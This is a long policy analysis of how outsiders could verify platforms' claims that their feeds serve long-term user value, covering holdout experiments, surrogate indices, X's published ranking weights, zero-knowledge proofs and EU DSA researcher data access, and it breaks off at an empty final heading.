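The new ranking appears to raise satisfaction by 0.6 points, although nobody gained from it. It drove away 300 people and made 200 others less happy. The problem shows up in retention, because 30% of the group given the new ranking has left, which is a good reason to publish retention next to every survey result. The company should also try to survey the people who left. If they still gave a score of 4, the average under the new ranking would be 5.8, below the holdout's 6.0.

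Real cases are harder to spot because fewer users leave, and they leave more slowly. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) shows that a change can look good in an A/B test because it greatly helps one segment of users, even though a seemingly minor loss in another does lasting damage. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this problem by comparing how long the people in each group had been on Facebook. The median was over 11 years in both groups and differed by only 11 days, and people with ads had been there longer on average, so there was little sign that ads had driven people away.

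A company can also make its live feed look better by neglecting the frozen one. If nobody retrains the holdout's models, they will have little data on new creators or topics, and the holdout's feed will get worse each month. Suppose the year's changes did nothing for users, but the stale models lowered the holdout's score by 0.2 points. The company could then report a gain of 0.2 points without falsifying any answers. Moehring and colleagues therefore want auditors to inspect both recommender systems and the make-up of the groups.

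But constantly retraining the holdout's models also causes problems. If the models learn from everyone's behaviour, they also learn from people who use the new feed, so the old feed is no longer really frozen. If they learn only from the holdout, they have far less data than the live system. Sigerson and colleagues warn that separating the data can create differences that would not exist after a launch. A company acting in good faith has to choose between these distortions, and outsiders should at least know which one it chose.

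The rest of the platform also affects the group whose feed is frozen. Twitter's control group still saw posts shared by people with personalised feeds, so Huszár and colleagues think their figures probably understate the effects of ranking. Creators also adapt to the main ranking. If it leads them to make better videos, both groups get some of the benefit, and the comparison misses that part. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept the same limit, since they measured what happens when one person stops seeing ads, which may differ from what would happen if everyone did.

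The company can also choose its metrics after seeing the results. Suppose it tracks 20 unrelated outcomes and the year's changes affected none of them. Each still has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant gain by luck, so the chance of at least one such gain is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. The company could then publish that outcome as its measure of long-term value. To prevent this, it could register its metrics, survey questions and group sizes before the year begins. The model bill only requires companies to disclose their metrics in the same annual report as the results, although an attorney general might be able to require earlier disclosure through the rules.

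### Predicting the long run from short tests

Companies prefer not to wait a year, so they often predict long-term effects from short tests. A common method is the surrogate index, developed by the economists Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang. An analyst uses old records to learn how early behaviour relates to a later outcome. The analyst then runs a short experiment, predicts the later outcome for each user, and compares the average predictions for the treatment and control groups.

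Suppose that, in the old records, 50% of people who opened an app on three days in a week were still active six months later, compared with 70% of those who opened it on five days. If a new ranking moves 10% of users from three days to five, the index predicts that retention will rise by two percentage points. But if the ranking does this by promoting clickbait, these users may soon tire of the app and leave, unlike the people in the old records who opened it on five days because they liked it.

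The method works only under certain assumptions, which *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) states formally. The groups in the short experiment must be comparable, and random assignment takes care of this. The other two assumptions are harder to satisfy:

- Surrogacy: among users with the same characteristics and early behaviour, those with the new feed have the same later outcomes as those with the old one.
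- Comparability: early behaviour predicts later outcomes in the experiment just as it did in the old records.

The clickbait example violates surrogacy because the ranking affects retention in a way that the first week's visits don't capture. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) gives a more ordinary case, in which a company offers discounts to subscribers. Here surrogacy requires that the discounts affect later retention and revenue only through short-term outcomes the company has already observed, such as what subscribers read and pay. Comparability may fail if the service or its users have changed since the company collected the old records.

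The records can also be misleading because hidden causes affect both current use and retention. People with a lot of free time use an app more this week and are more likely to still use it next year, but getting a busy person to use it more this week may not make them more likely to stay. Ignoring such causes leads to overestimates of long-term effects, according to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024). At worst, the index predicts a long-term gain from a change that increases engagement but reduces retention.

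Most of the practitioners at the workshop thought that short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Two organisations said that their surrogate indices generally led to the same launch decisions as the long-run results. This is a fair argument against requiring a company to wait a year before making a minor change, such as resizing a button.

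It's much less reassuring for claims about long-term value. The workshop named changes to content quality or relevance as one of the main exceptions, and a switch from engagement to long-term value is often such a change. Many participants also doubted that the surrogate index's assumptions hold on their own platforms. In a 21-month experiment at Pandora, predictions from ordinary user data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. And companies usually want to predict retention or revenue, so even a perfect prediction wouldn't show whether users were glad they stayed.

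A surrogate can also stop predicting the long-term outcome when a company optimises for it. In one workshop participant's hypothetical example, activity on day seven has predicted activity on day 60 in past experiments. A team then sends notifications every seven days to raise day-seven activity, which no longer predicts day-60 activity as it did before, and anyone who sees only the forecast can't tell that this has happened.

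Outsiders can't check a surrogate index without results from long experiments of the same kind, which the company holds. Even companies often have too few. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) proposes a method that relaxes both assumptions by using aggregate results from many past experiments, which companies could share more easily than records of individual users. But the method needs at least as many long experiments as there are time points in the short one, and usually many more. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is "simply no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment".

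### Has anyone adopted public holdouts?

Moehring and colleagues proposed in March 2025 that platforms publish regular, audited holdout results. No platform appears to have started doing so since, and no legislature appears to have required it. Part of the reason is that engineers have to maintain an old version of the service and some users miss out on real improvements. But many platforms already keep private holdout groups, and at least seven have run tests of a single feature for three months or more.

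Two US states have considered laws that closely follow the model bill. The Illinois General Assembly's *Better Social Media Feeds Act* (2026) would require holdouts of at least 12 months, yearly publication and an annual audit at the company's expense. It went to a Senate committee in February 2026, and the General Assembly's record from that spring shows no later action. NPR Illinois' *Illinois bill limits how social media companies can target feeds to children* (2026) reports that lawmakers passed a different bill on the final day of the session, which adjusts feeds and other features for children based on the age set on their device.

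The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4380* (2026) contains the same holdout duties. The only action on its House companion bill was a referral to committee in March, according to track.mn's *HF3980*. An Alabama bill included other parts of the plan, such as disclosure of ranking weights, but not holdouts, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *KGI Applauds Introduction of State Legislative Provisions* (2026).

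A Minnesota law passed in 2024 is the nearest thing to a public holdout in force. It requires social media companies to describe every product experiment on 1,000 or more users (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *2025 Minnesota Statutes*, 2025). They must also report how each version affected people's viewing of content that users rate as high or low quality, that matches or conflicts with their stated preferences, or that breaks the platform's rules. These reports could be very useful because they would show whether a ranking gives people more of what they say they want. Lawfare's *How Tech Regulation Can Leverage Product Experimentation Results* similarly proposes that platforms record which metrics each experiment did and did not affect.

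But Minnesota's requirement sets no minimum length for an experiment, and its list of outcomes includes neither retention nor satisfaction with the service as a whole. The requirement could also produce a huge number of results, because large platforms run so many tests. If none of 10,000 changes had any effect on a given outcome, about 250 would still show a statistically significant improvement by chance. A company could advertise those, and outsiders would need the full set of results to interpret them.

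Minnesota's law took effect in July 2025, and the trade association NetChoice sued to block part of it. NetChoice argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling speech and interfering with editorial decisions (MLex, *NetChoice sues Minnesota over social media disclosure law*, 2025). A 2026 amendment keeps the requirement on product experiments. A holdout law would probably face the same challenge, and companies would have more money at stake. The model bill allows damages of at least $5,000 per user for each violation, so one violation affecting a million users could cost a company $5 billion.

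## Published ranking rules and source code

Publishing ranking rules is much cheaper for a company than running a public holdout, and EU law already requires a basic version of it. The rules can show whether a measure of value has any weight in the score that orders a feed, but not whether the feed leaves users better off. They are evidence only if the company runs what it publishes.

### What Article 27 requires

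The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's law on online services. Its Article 27, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms to set out the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions, along with any options users have to change them. Platforms must explain why they suggest certain items, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance.

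This duty isn't limited to the very large platforms, as Verfassungsblog (2023) notes. But it excludes search engines, and the law firm Freshfields points out that a platform needn't describe every parameter it uses. Article 27 also doesn't ask for numbers, or for the metrics by which a company chooses between two versions of its ranking. A platform can write a good deal about its signals without revealing what it is trying to achieve. (The largest services must also pay auditors to check their compliance.)

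Of the platforms covered in the March 2025 review by Moehring and colleagues, only TikTok and Snap said anything about weights, and both reported that engagement counts most. No platform gave the relative weights of its predictions or its metrics for judging systems and teams. Meta's page on the Instagram feed, one of the more detailed, listed some but not all of the signals used to predict whether a user will spend more than ten seconds on the first post.

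X has since gone much further by publishing its weights as numbers, but YouTube and Meta still don't publish the weights on their survey predictions. Meta's remark about "tier 0" retention hints at which metrics decide a launch and is the closest thing to a disclosure of them. But it comes from an engineering post about one model, and Meta did not list the other metrics or say how it trades them off.

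### X's code releases

Twitter, as X was then called, first published its ranking code in March 2023. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics highlighted a file in which a like was worth half a retweet, a reply 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author responded to 75. A later analysis, *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, gives a reply a weight of 13.5 and a like 0.5. Twitter changed the file at least once soon after releasing it, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, which may explain the difference. On either figure, Twitter weighted replies far more heavily than likes. The institute also welcomed the large weight on predicted negative feedback, because it meant that people could improve their feed by marking what they didn't want.

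The release left out the trained models and the data. "There's zero of the good trained model data anywhere," a software developer told Fortune (2023). Outsiders therefore knew the weight given to a predicted reply, but they couldn't calculate the prediction for any post, so they couldn't reproduce any post's score.

In January 2026 X released the code of a new ranking system. Musk promised to release the code again every four weeks, with notes on what had changed, as PPC Land reported. But X had removed the weights from this version for "security reasons", according to Dataconomy, so outsiders knew less about the formula than they had three years earlier.

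An update in May still left out the weights. Roberg, in *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile*, found that the code referred to more than 60 named parameters, including the weights, that were missing from the release. X did include a two-layer miniature of its ranking model that anyone could run. Its documentation also listed the 15 actions that the model predicts, from likes, replies and time spent on a post to blocks and reports. None of these is a survey answer or concerns whether users were glad of the time they spent, so the published formula omitted regret, the basis of Musk's "unregretted user-minutes". X might still have measured regret when deciding what to launch, but the documentation doesn't cover those decisions.

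Musk then promised in July to publish the entire codebase and to invite outside reviewers to check that the running system matches it (TechNews, *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開*, 2026). There was reason to be sceptical because X's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short (Hutchinson, *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, 2026).

The 13 August release was much better than the earlier ones. It included the weights and many of the filters, and made the public codebase 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X also gave regular posters a file showing whether its systems had labelled their account or posts. X withheld the live model's trained parameters, the prompts for its content checks, the ads auction and several cut-offs, which it replaced with the placeholder 9.99.

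Outsiders can now follow changes from one release to the next, and Mick has done so since the summer. Between August and December, the penalty for a predicted "not interested" click fell relative to the weight on a predicted like. The click's weight went from −43.2 to −55.72, but the weight on a like rose proportionally more, from 0.5 to 0.708. A predicted "not interested" click therefore cancelled out about 86 predicted likes in August and 79 in December. Although the weight on a report stayed at −234, the number of likes it cancelled out fell from 468 to about 331.

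The December code also contains labels for posts that fish for replies. X's description says these posts get no credit for predicted replies, but the final switch for this rule is missing from the public code. Mick thinks it is probably on but can't confirm it. Outsiders also can't tell from the weights why X changed them. They can see that the penalty on "not interested" changed four times in four months, but not which experiments X ran or which metric had to improve.

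It is also hard to tell whether X runs the public code. Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub* that X's head of product, Keith Coleman, said the aim was to let people audit the ranking code, and that unnamed scientists saw it before publication. But Musk's promised reviewers would have to inspect the servers, not just read the code in advance.

### How a weight of 10 loses to a weight of 1

Suppose a platform publishes a formula with two terms, and everything in it is true. It gives a weight of 10 to the predicted chance that a user will call a post worthwhile in a survey, and a weight of 1 to the predicted chance of a like. Most readers would conclude that the survey matters ten times as much. Here are two posts competing for the top of the feed:

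| | Weight | Prediction, post A | Adds to A | Prediction, post B | Adds to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Worthwhile" in a survey | 10 | 0.71 | 7.10 | 0.70 | 7.00 |
| Like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| **Score** | | | **7.20** | | **7.40** |

Post A has the higher survey prediction, but post B ranks first. The survey predictions differ by only 0.01, which gives A 0.1 points, while the like predictions differ by 0.3, which gives B 0.3 points. The survey term supplies about 95% or more of each score, but it doesn't decide the order here because a ranking depends only on the differences between posts.

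Survey predictions are especially prone to this. A model that can barely predict people's answers will predict close to the average answer for nearly every post. One platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 to the practitioners' workshop. At that level, a well-calibrated model's predictions vary only a fifth as much as the answers do. A company could therefore truthfully announce that it had raised the weight on its survey term, even if doing so changed very few feeds.

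Moehring and colleagues propose multiplying each weight by the standard deviation (typical spread) of its signal. If the survey signal has a raw weight of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.01, its adjusted weight is 0.1. If the like signal has a raw weight of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, its adjusted weight is 0.3. The survey signal would need a raw weight of 30 to match it. The adjustment also prevents a platform from making a weight look smaller by changing units. A platform that measures predicted viewing time in seconds instead of minutes can divide the raw weight by 60 without changing the ranking, but the adjusted weight stays the same.

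Nobody outside X can make this adjustment for X's weights, because it requires knowing how much the live model's predictions vary across real posts. The miniature model might give a rough idea, but its predictions may well vary differently because it is much smaller. X's weight of −234 on reports is by far the largest in magnitude of those discussed here, but reports are so rare that this weight may change the order of posts less often than the weight on replies does.

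Even adjusted weights are averages. The spread across the platform can be much larger than the spread among the few hundred posts one user might see, because an earlier stage has already removed most unsuitable posts. Moehring and colleagues therefore also want platforms to report any groups of users, such as new accounts, for whom the weights differ.

### When a single model does the ranking

Weights are easiest to interpret when they apply to things people can count. Early feeds multiplied a weight directly by a count, such as the number of comments on a post. Today most weights apply to predictions, and the important decisions happen inside the model that makes those predictions. X's 2023 code had hundreds of hand-designed features, according to *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*. X has since removed all of them, and the model now infers what is relevant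 from each user's history. An analyst might once have found a rule in the code favouring some kind of post, but any such preference is now spread across the trained parameters of a general-purpose neural network.

Dataconomy quotes the computer scientist John Thickstun as saying that decisions are moving beyond the understanding of "even the internal engineers". Even complete public code can therefore reveal less about how the system works than the old code did. Outsiders could study the model by comparing its scores for pairs of posts that differ in one respect, such as tone, but they would need the trained model to do so.

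X still keeps its weights outside the model, where people can read them. If a company instead has its network produce the final score, it builds the weights into the training examples. Suppose it labels each past view with 1 point if the user liked the post and 5 points if the user replied. The network learns to predict these points, so a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply should get 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15, and so should a post with no chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply.

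With perfect predictions, this gives the same ranking as adding up separate terms. But the network outputs only a single number, 0.15, so nobody can see whether likes or replies produced it. Changing the value of a reply also means retraining the network. For such systems, Moehring and colleagues want the company to publish how it assigns the points, or the reward function if the model learns by trial and error. This is a sensible minimum because it shows what the company rewards, though not which patterns the network has learned to associate with the reward.

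### Proving which model ranked a feed

A company that wants to keep its model secret could still prove that it used that model. Daniel Kang and colleagues proposed this for Twitter in 2023, soon after the first code release. It works in three steps:

1. The company publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's parameters. The commitment doesn't reveal the parameters, but the company can't later switch to another model and still match it.
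2. When the model scores a post, the company also produces a zero-knowledge proof. This is a piece of data showing that the committed model, given a certain input, produces that score.
3. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the model.

Proofs are quick to check but slow to produce. *zkLLM*, a 2024 paper by Haochen Sun and colleagues, reports that proving one calculation by a language model with up to 13 billion parameters takes under 15 minutes. The calculation itself normally takes about a second. Ranking models can be far smaller, but X gathers a few thousand posts for a single request, so proving every score in every feed is impractical.

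Random checks would take much less computation. If a company secretly uses a different model for 1% of requests, an auditor who demands proofs for 300 randomly chosen requests has a 95% chance of catching at least one substitution, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. The company would have to commit to its scores for every request before learning which requests the auditor will check.

Even with a valid proof, the company could give the model a false history for the user or remove a post before the model scores it, because the company supplies the input. The proof covers those steps only if the company commits to them as well. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), by Suppakit Waiwitlikhit, Kang and colleagues, later extended the idea to training. It describes a protocol in which a company commits to its training data, proves that the model came from that data, and answers auditors'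 questions with further proofs. In principle, a platform could use this to prove its adjusted weights while keeping the model secret. But the proofs would be just as valid if the platform had made up the survey answers before committing to them.

None of this shows whether the ranking is good. In the example above, a proof would confirm that post A scored 7.20 and post B 7.40, even if the user would, on reflection, much rather have seen post A. A study of X summarised by Stanford HAI found that the feed conflicted with users' values. That finding required a survey of users, and no proof about the model could have replaced the survey.

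### One set of metrics for the public, another for staff

Ranking weights change every few weeks, and the metrics a company uses to judge its teams determine which changes it keeps. Those metrics are therefore more informative than the weights, but they are also easier to misreport. Moehring and colleagues warn that a platform could easily judge its teams by one set of metrics and publish another, because outsiders have nothing to compare the published set with.

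A company can mislead outsiders about what it optimises without lying outright. Suppose it tests two versions of its feed. The first raises surveyed satisfaction by 0.5% and lowers daily sessions by 0.2%. The second lowers satisfaction by 0.1% and raises sessions by 0.4%. The company publishes satisfaction as its measure of long-term user value, pays its ranking team according to sessions, and launches the second version. It calculates the published measure correctly, but that measure had no influence on the decision.

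A large platform may track hundreds or thousands of metrics, and publishing them all wouldn't show which take priority when they conflict. Moehring and colleagues therefore want platforms to disclose the few metrics used to evaluate their ranking teams, and want independent auditors to check them. They say it "should be cause for alarm" if those metrics only ever concern engagement.

An auditor with access to past experiments could also examine what the company did when its metrics disagreed. If satisfaction and the number of sessions moved in opposite directions in 100 tests, and the company chose the version with more sessions in 90 of them, then satisfaction has little influence on its decisions, regardless of its official targets. The auditor would need records of the changes the company tested and abandoned as well as those it launched.

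Regulators can check a platform's satisfaction figures without platform data by surveying users independently. Moehring and colleagues note that regulators in the UK and Australia already run regular surveys of people's experiences online. If a platform reports rising satisfaction but an independent survey of its users finds a clear fall, the platform needs to explain the difference. However, such a survey can't show which metric the platform used to decide on a launch.

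### The case for secrecy

Companies have two main reasons to keep these details private. Rivals might copy them, and spammers might exploit them.

The worry about rivals is reasonable for team metrics, which can reveal a product before its launch, and Moehring and colleagues would allow exceptions in such cases. The worry is less convincing for ranking weights. X has published its weights under a licence that lets anyone reuse the code, and a rival who copies them still lacks X's users and their data. For companies that disagree, Moehring and colleagues suggest publishing only the overall distribution of the weights and which quarter of the list each adjusted weight falls into. This protects the exact numbers but gives outsiders less detail. X's formula now has 31 scores, according to Mick, so each quarter would contain seven or eight, and outsiders couldn't tell the most important score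 from the eighth.

The worry about spammers is better supported. Once X revealed that a predicted link copy is worth 40 predicted likes, asking followers to copy a link became an obvious trick, though few people would have thought of it otherwise. X's code now names a check for "copy link bait", and Mick's commentary is largely a guide for people who want their posts to spread. This shows that creators read the weights as instructions, but it doesn't prove that publication caused the problem, since people begged for likes and replies long before X released any code. X publishes the weights but withholds some of its filters' cut-offs. That compromise seems about right, because a spammer who knows the exact limit can stay just below it.

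The harm from publishing a ranking weight depends on what the weight rewards. Creators can easily ask for replies, so publishing a large weight on replies invites abuse. Getting strangers to say in a random survey that a video was worth their time is harder, and often requires making a better video. The risk of manipulation is therefore a weak reason to keep secret the terms meant to capture long-term value. It is an even weaker reason to keep team metrics secret, since a spammer gains almost nothing from knowing that a company pays its engineers to raise satisfaction.

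## Researcher access to platform data under EU law

A company's own experiments and surveys might show whether its feed leaves people better off, which ranking weights can't. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets researchers request such data, and it applies to Facebook, YouTube, TikTok, X and Pinterest. As of September 2026, however, no researcher had obtained non-public data through it.

### Public and non-public data

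Article 40 covers platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. There were 25 in 2025, and the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Research under Article 40 must concern systemic risks, which are the categories of harm that Article 34 names and that these services must assess and reduce.

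Paragraph 12 covers data already public on the service, such as posts, comments and view counts. Researchers apply directly to the company, which must respond without undue delay and provide the data in real time where technically possible, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). Both universities and non-profit groups can apply. In October 2025, for example, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch and its partners asked six large platforms for regular lists of their most-viewed content in EU countries.

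Public data is of little use for checking claims about long-term value. If a platform gave replies less weight in its ranking, researchers might see argumentative posts lose views. But view counts don't show who saw a post, which other posts the platform ranked too low to appear, or whether any viewer was glad to have seen it.

Paragraph 4 covers non-public data, including a company's logs, surveys and experiments. Only vetted researchers can get it. They apply for that status, for one specific project, to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that supervises the DSA. Applicants must meet the conditions for public data (independence from commercial interests, disclosed funding and adequate security), and must also belong to a research organisation and commit to publishing their results free of charge. They needn't be based in the EU, as *Data Access for Researchers under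 the Digital Services Act* points out, but the risks they study must arise there.

### From application to decision

Article 40 sets out the basic procedure. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), usually called the delegated act, provides the details.

1. The researchers apply through an online portal, either to the coordinator in their own country or to the one where the platform has its EU base. A home coordinator adds a first opinion and passes the application on.
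2. The coordinator in the platform's country has 80 working days to send the platform a "reasoned request" for the data, or to tell the researchers why it won't. It can take longer if it explains the delay.
3. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes to the request, and the coordinator has 15 days to decide on them.
4. If the platform disagrees with that decision, it has five working days to propose mediation. The coordinator can refuse to take part. Otherwise mediation must begin within 20 working days of the proposal and end within another 40, and the platform pays for it.
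5. If mediation fails, the coordinator's decision stands, and the platform must give access by the date in the request.

If every step takes its full time, the process takes 145 working days and 30 calendar days, or nearly eight months. A platform can also go to court. In Ireland, a platform that thinks the researchers aren't entitled to any data may have to appeal as soon as it receives the request, according to the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*. A researcher who wants to compare two platforms needs two applications.

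The platform can ask for changes only if it doesn't have the data, or if giving access would seriously endanger the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. If the platform says it doesn't have the data, the coordinator checks whether the data really doesn't exist or is out of the platform's reach, for example because of encryption. If the platform objects on security or confidentiality grounds, the coordinator weighs how likely and how severe the harm would be, and whether the planned security measures already prevent it.

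Those measures can be demanding. The coordinator may let researchers download the data or restrict them to a secure processing environment, where they can analyse the data but not take it away. The environment's operator must give each researcher an individual login, record all access and provide enough computing power for the project. Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, told a conference in Hamburg that applicants also need a data protection impact assessment and must follow the ISO 27001 and 27002 security standards, according to notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026).

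TikTok's *Vetted researcher data access* suggests providing data through the company's own Virtual Compute Environment or Dropbox, though the Irish coordinator makes the final choice. Because the operator of the access system has to log what researchers do, a platform that hosts its own data may be able to see which parts of it a critic is examining. A third-party host would avoid this. The delegated act does stop platforms from restricting researchers' software and requires them to supply codebooks and logs of changes to their systems.

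### What researchers may request

Recital 13 of the delegated act, part of the introduction that explains the rules, includes "the results of A/B tests" in its examples of data that researchers can request. The other examples include the posts each user saw, how each user engaged with them, and the data behind personalised recommendations. Researchers had asked for access to A/B test results during the consultation, according to Bruns. A recital doesn't create a duty by itself, but this one makes it hard for a platform to argue that its experiments are off limits in principle.

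A platform could still argue, though weakly, that the recital doesn't cover holdouts. The recital refers to testing new features "prior to their deployment", which clearly describes a two-week launch test, whereas in a holdout most users already have the new features. But the recital's list is open-ended and also includes individual records of what users saw and did. The recital doesn't mention satisfaction surveys either, although answers that a company collects from its users are plainly data related to those users.

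Researchers also have to describe data they have never seen, so platforms must publish catalogues of what they hold. The catalogues need not be complete, and researchers can request data that isn't listed. Weller called the existing catalogues underdeveloped and highly superficial. TikTok sorts the examples in its catalogue by type of risk, and one group covers public health, minors and well-being.

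The companies' technical publications are often a better guide to what data exists. For example, Meta has described its A/B test of survey predictions for Facebook Reels, so a researcher could request the full results knowing that they exist.

Neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data", which could cause trouble. Platforms tend to read the word as aggregated, anonymised and predefined sets of numbers, according to a summary of *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026). Such numbers may be enough to measure the average effect of an experiment. But they would leave out any memo in which a team explains why it launched a version that users liked less, which would be some of the best evidence of what the company optimises for.

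### Does long-term user value count as a systemic risk?

Article 34 lists illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to elections and public security, and a last group that includes the protection of minors and "serious negative consequences" for a person's physical and mental well-being. It doesn't mention long-term user value, so an application that asked only whether a feed meets people's considered wishes would probably fail. Researchers need to connect the question to one of the listed harms.

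A study of well-being, the obvious choice, would detect the worst failures of long-term value, such as compulsive use that people regret, but miss the milder ones. A feed can serve its users much less well than it could without making anyone ill. The user in the earlier example would have preferred post A to post B, but seeing post B did them no serious harm.

The word "serious" is a further obstacle, since ranking changes usually move well-being by less than 0.05 SD. A small average change can still matter on a large platform. Suppose well-being follows a normal distribution and the worst-off 2.28% of users are in serious distress. If a new ranking lowered everyone's well-being by 0.03 SD, that share would rise to 2.44%. On a platform with 45 million users, that is roughly 75,000 more people. It would help an applicant to include a calculation like this.

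The case is easier to make for minors. Article 34 covers any negative effect on their protection, even if it is not serious, and lists the rights of the child separately among the fundamental rights. Regulators also care about the subject. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), a review from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, concentrates on children's safety and addictive design. However, results for teenagers may not hold for adults.

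Vetted researchers can also study whether the measures a platform takes to reduce its risks work, and this third option may be the best fit. If a company's risk assessment presents satisfaction surveys, or less reliance on engagement, as a way to protect users, researchers can study whether that change in ranking helped. This is almost the same as testing whether ranking by the company's measure has the claimed effect. But researchers can only do this if the company has described its ranking as a safeguard.

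### A request for experiment and survey results

Suppose a video platform says that it ranks by predicted survey answers and that this serves users better in the long run. An application to check the claim might look like this in outline:

| Part of the application | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Does adding survey predictions to the ranking reduce regretted and compulsive use, among minors and among heavy users? |
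| Systemic risk | Mental well-being and the protection of minors. If the risk assessment lists the change, also whether it works as a safeguard |
| Experiments | Every A/B test and holdout of the survey predictions in the past three years, including versions the company dropped |
| Results by group and month | Users assigned, users still active, time spent, survey invitations, answers, average answer and standard deviation |
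| Surveys | The wording of every question the company tried, and who received it |
| Separate figures | Under-18s, the heaviest 1% of users, new accounts |
| Context | Logs of ranking changes, the metrics for each test and the launch decision |
| Form of access | Tables for groups. Individual records for a random sample only, in a secure environment |
| Publication | All averages with margins of error, and no figures for very small groups |

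The request includes user counts because a company could otherwise hide how many users left. It also includes discarded questions, which could reveal wordings that produced unflattering results, and dropped versions, which could reveal tests in which the company chose engagement over satisfaction.

The group tables contain no personal data, and they are enough to calculate an effect. Say the platform asked under-18s how glad they were of the time they spent, on a scale from 1 to 5. The group without survey predictions gave 2,000 answers with an average of 3.40. The group with them gave 100,000 answers with an average of 3.34. The standard deviation is 1.1 in both. The predictions then lowered the average by 0.06 points, with a margin of error of

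1.96 × 1.1 × √(1/2,000 + 1/100,000) ≈ 0.05

The true loss is probably between 0.01 and 0.11 points, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The researchers need the individual records only to check that the company filled in the table correctly.

Researchers who request data on a platform's experiments must show that everything they ask for is necessary and proportionate, so a request for every experiment the platform ever ran would surely fail. But if they ask for a single test, their findings will largely depend on which tests the company chose to publicise. A reasonable compromise is to ask for all tests of one ranking change.

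The platform might answer that it never ran a holdout. The request would end there, because Article 40 gives access to existing data and can't be used to make a company run an experiment. The answer would still be useful, because a company that claims lasting benefits but tells a regulator it has no long-term test has admitted that it doesn't know whether the benefits last.

### Why logs alone rarely show cause and effect

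Researchers who have only a platform's logs can tell what each person saw and did, but usually not what the ranking caused. The ranking shows posts to the people predicted to respond well to them, so people who see different posts already differed before seeing them.

In the hypothetical example below, a platform has 1,000 settled users and 1,000 restless ones. The ranking shows more "worthwhile" posts to settled users because those users tend to give high ratings. The posts have no effect on whether anyone stays.

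| | Saw many "worthwhile" posts | Saw few |
|---|---|---|
| Settled users | 800, of whom 720 stay | 200, of whom 180 stay |
| Restless users | 200, of whom 100 stay | 800, of whom 400 stay |
| **Share who stay** | **82%** | **58%** |

A company could truthfully report that people who see many worthwhile posts are 24 percentage points more likely to stay, even if 90% of settled users and 50% of restless users stay whether or not they see many such posts. A researcher who knew which users were restless would see that there is no difference within either group. But people may be restless because of an exam, a divorce or a new job, none of which appears in the logs.

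Logs occasionally contain something close to an experiment. If a platform introduced a new ranking in Spain three months before Portugal, for reasons unrelated to their users, researchers could compare how behaviour changed in the two countries. The records of system changes that platforms must supply would help researchers find such cases. But they will be rare, and other differences between the two countries could easily hide an effect of 0.03 SD. Records from a randomised A/B test don't have this problem, because the platform assigns users to each ranking at random.

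A paragraph 4 request could therefore establish some of the five propositions more fully than others. It could most easily confirm that the measure exists, because researchers could inspect the survey questions and answers. It could also establish much about the measure's weight. Researchers could use the scores of individual posts to calculate how much each prediction varies, a figure missing from X's published code, and could examine past launch decisions to see whether the measure influenced them.

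Validity is harder to check, because a company's own survey results can't show that the company asked the right question. But the delegated act allows researchers to combine platform data with other sources. They could recruit consenting users, ask them a month later which parts of their time on the platform they regret, and link the answers to the platform's predictions for the same people. For the last two propositions, that ranking by the measure helps users and that the gain lasts, researchers depend on experiments the company has already run, because Article 40 doesn't let them change anyone's feed.

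### Privacy, trade secrets and the replies

Platforms objected strongly to vetted access while the Commission was drafting the rules. According to Bruns, they argued that their data is highly sensitive and that researchers couldn't be trusted to handle it. Weller replied that the same companies regularly sell such data.

That reply is fair, but the risk remains, because a person's viewing history can reveal an illness or a sexual orientation even without a name attached. Platforms can point to a real misuse of research data, the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an academic's quiz app. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) include privacy itself among the rights that large services must protect when they manage systemic risks.

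The delegated act matches the security required to the data requested. Applicants must identify the privacy risks and explain how they will reduce them, and the coordinator can consult the data protection authority. Once a coordinator has issued a request, the platform is legally obliged to hand over the personal data it covers. That obligation is a valid basis for sharing the data under EU privacy law, so the platform cannot refuse on the ground that it lacks one. Researchers checking claims about long-term value can avoid most of the privacy risk by starting with tables of group-level data.

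On trade secrets, the Commission says commercial considerations can change how a platform gives access but don't automatically justify a refusal. For example, a coordinator might require a secure environment or a confidentiality agreement. This seems right for ranking models, which a rival could copy, but less suitable for experiment results. A rival couldn't build a feed from the finding that users regretted 0.06 points more of their time, and a confidentiality agreement that prevented researchers from publishing it would defeat the purpose of the access.

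### The record so far

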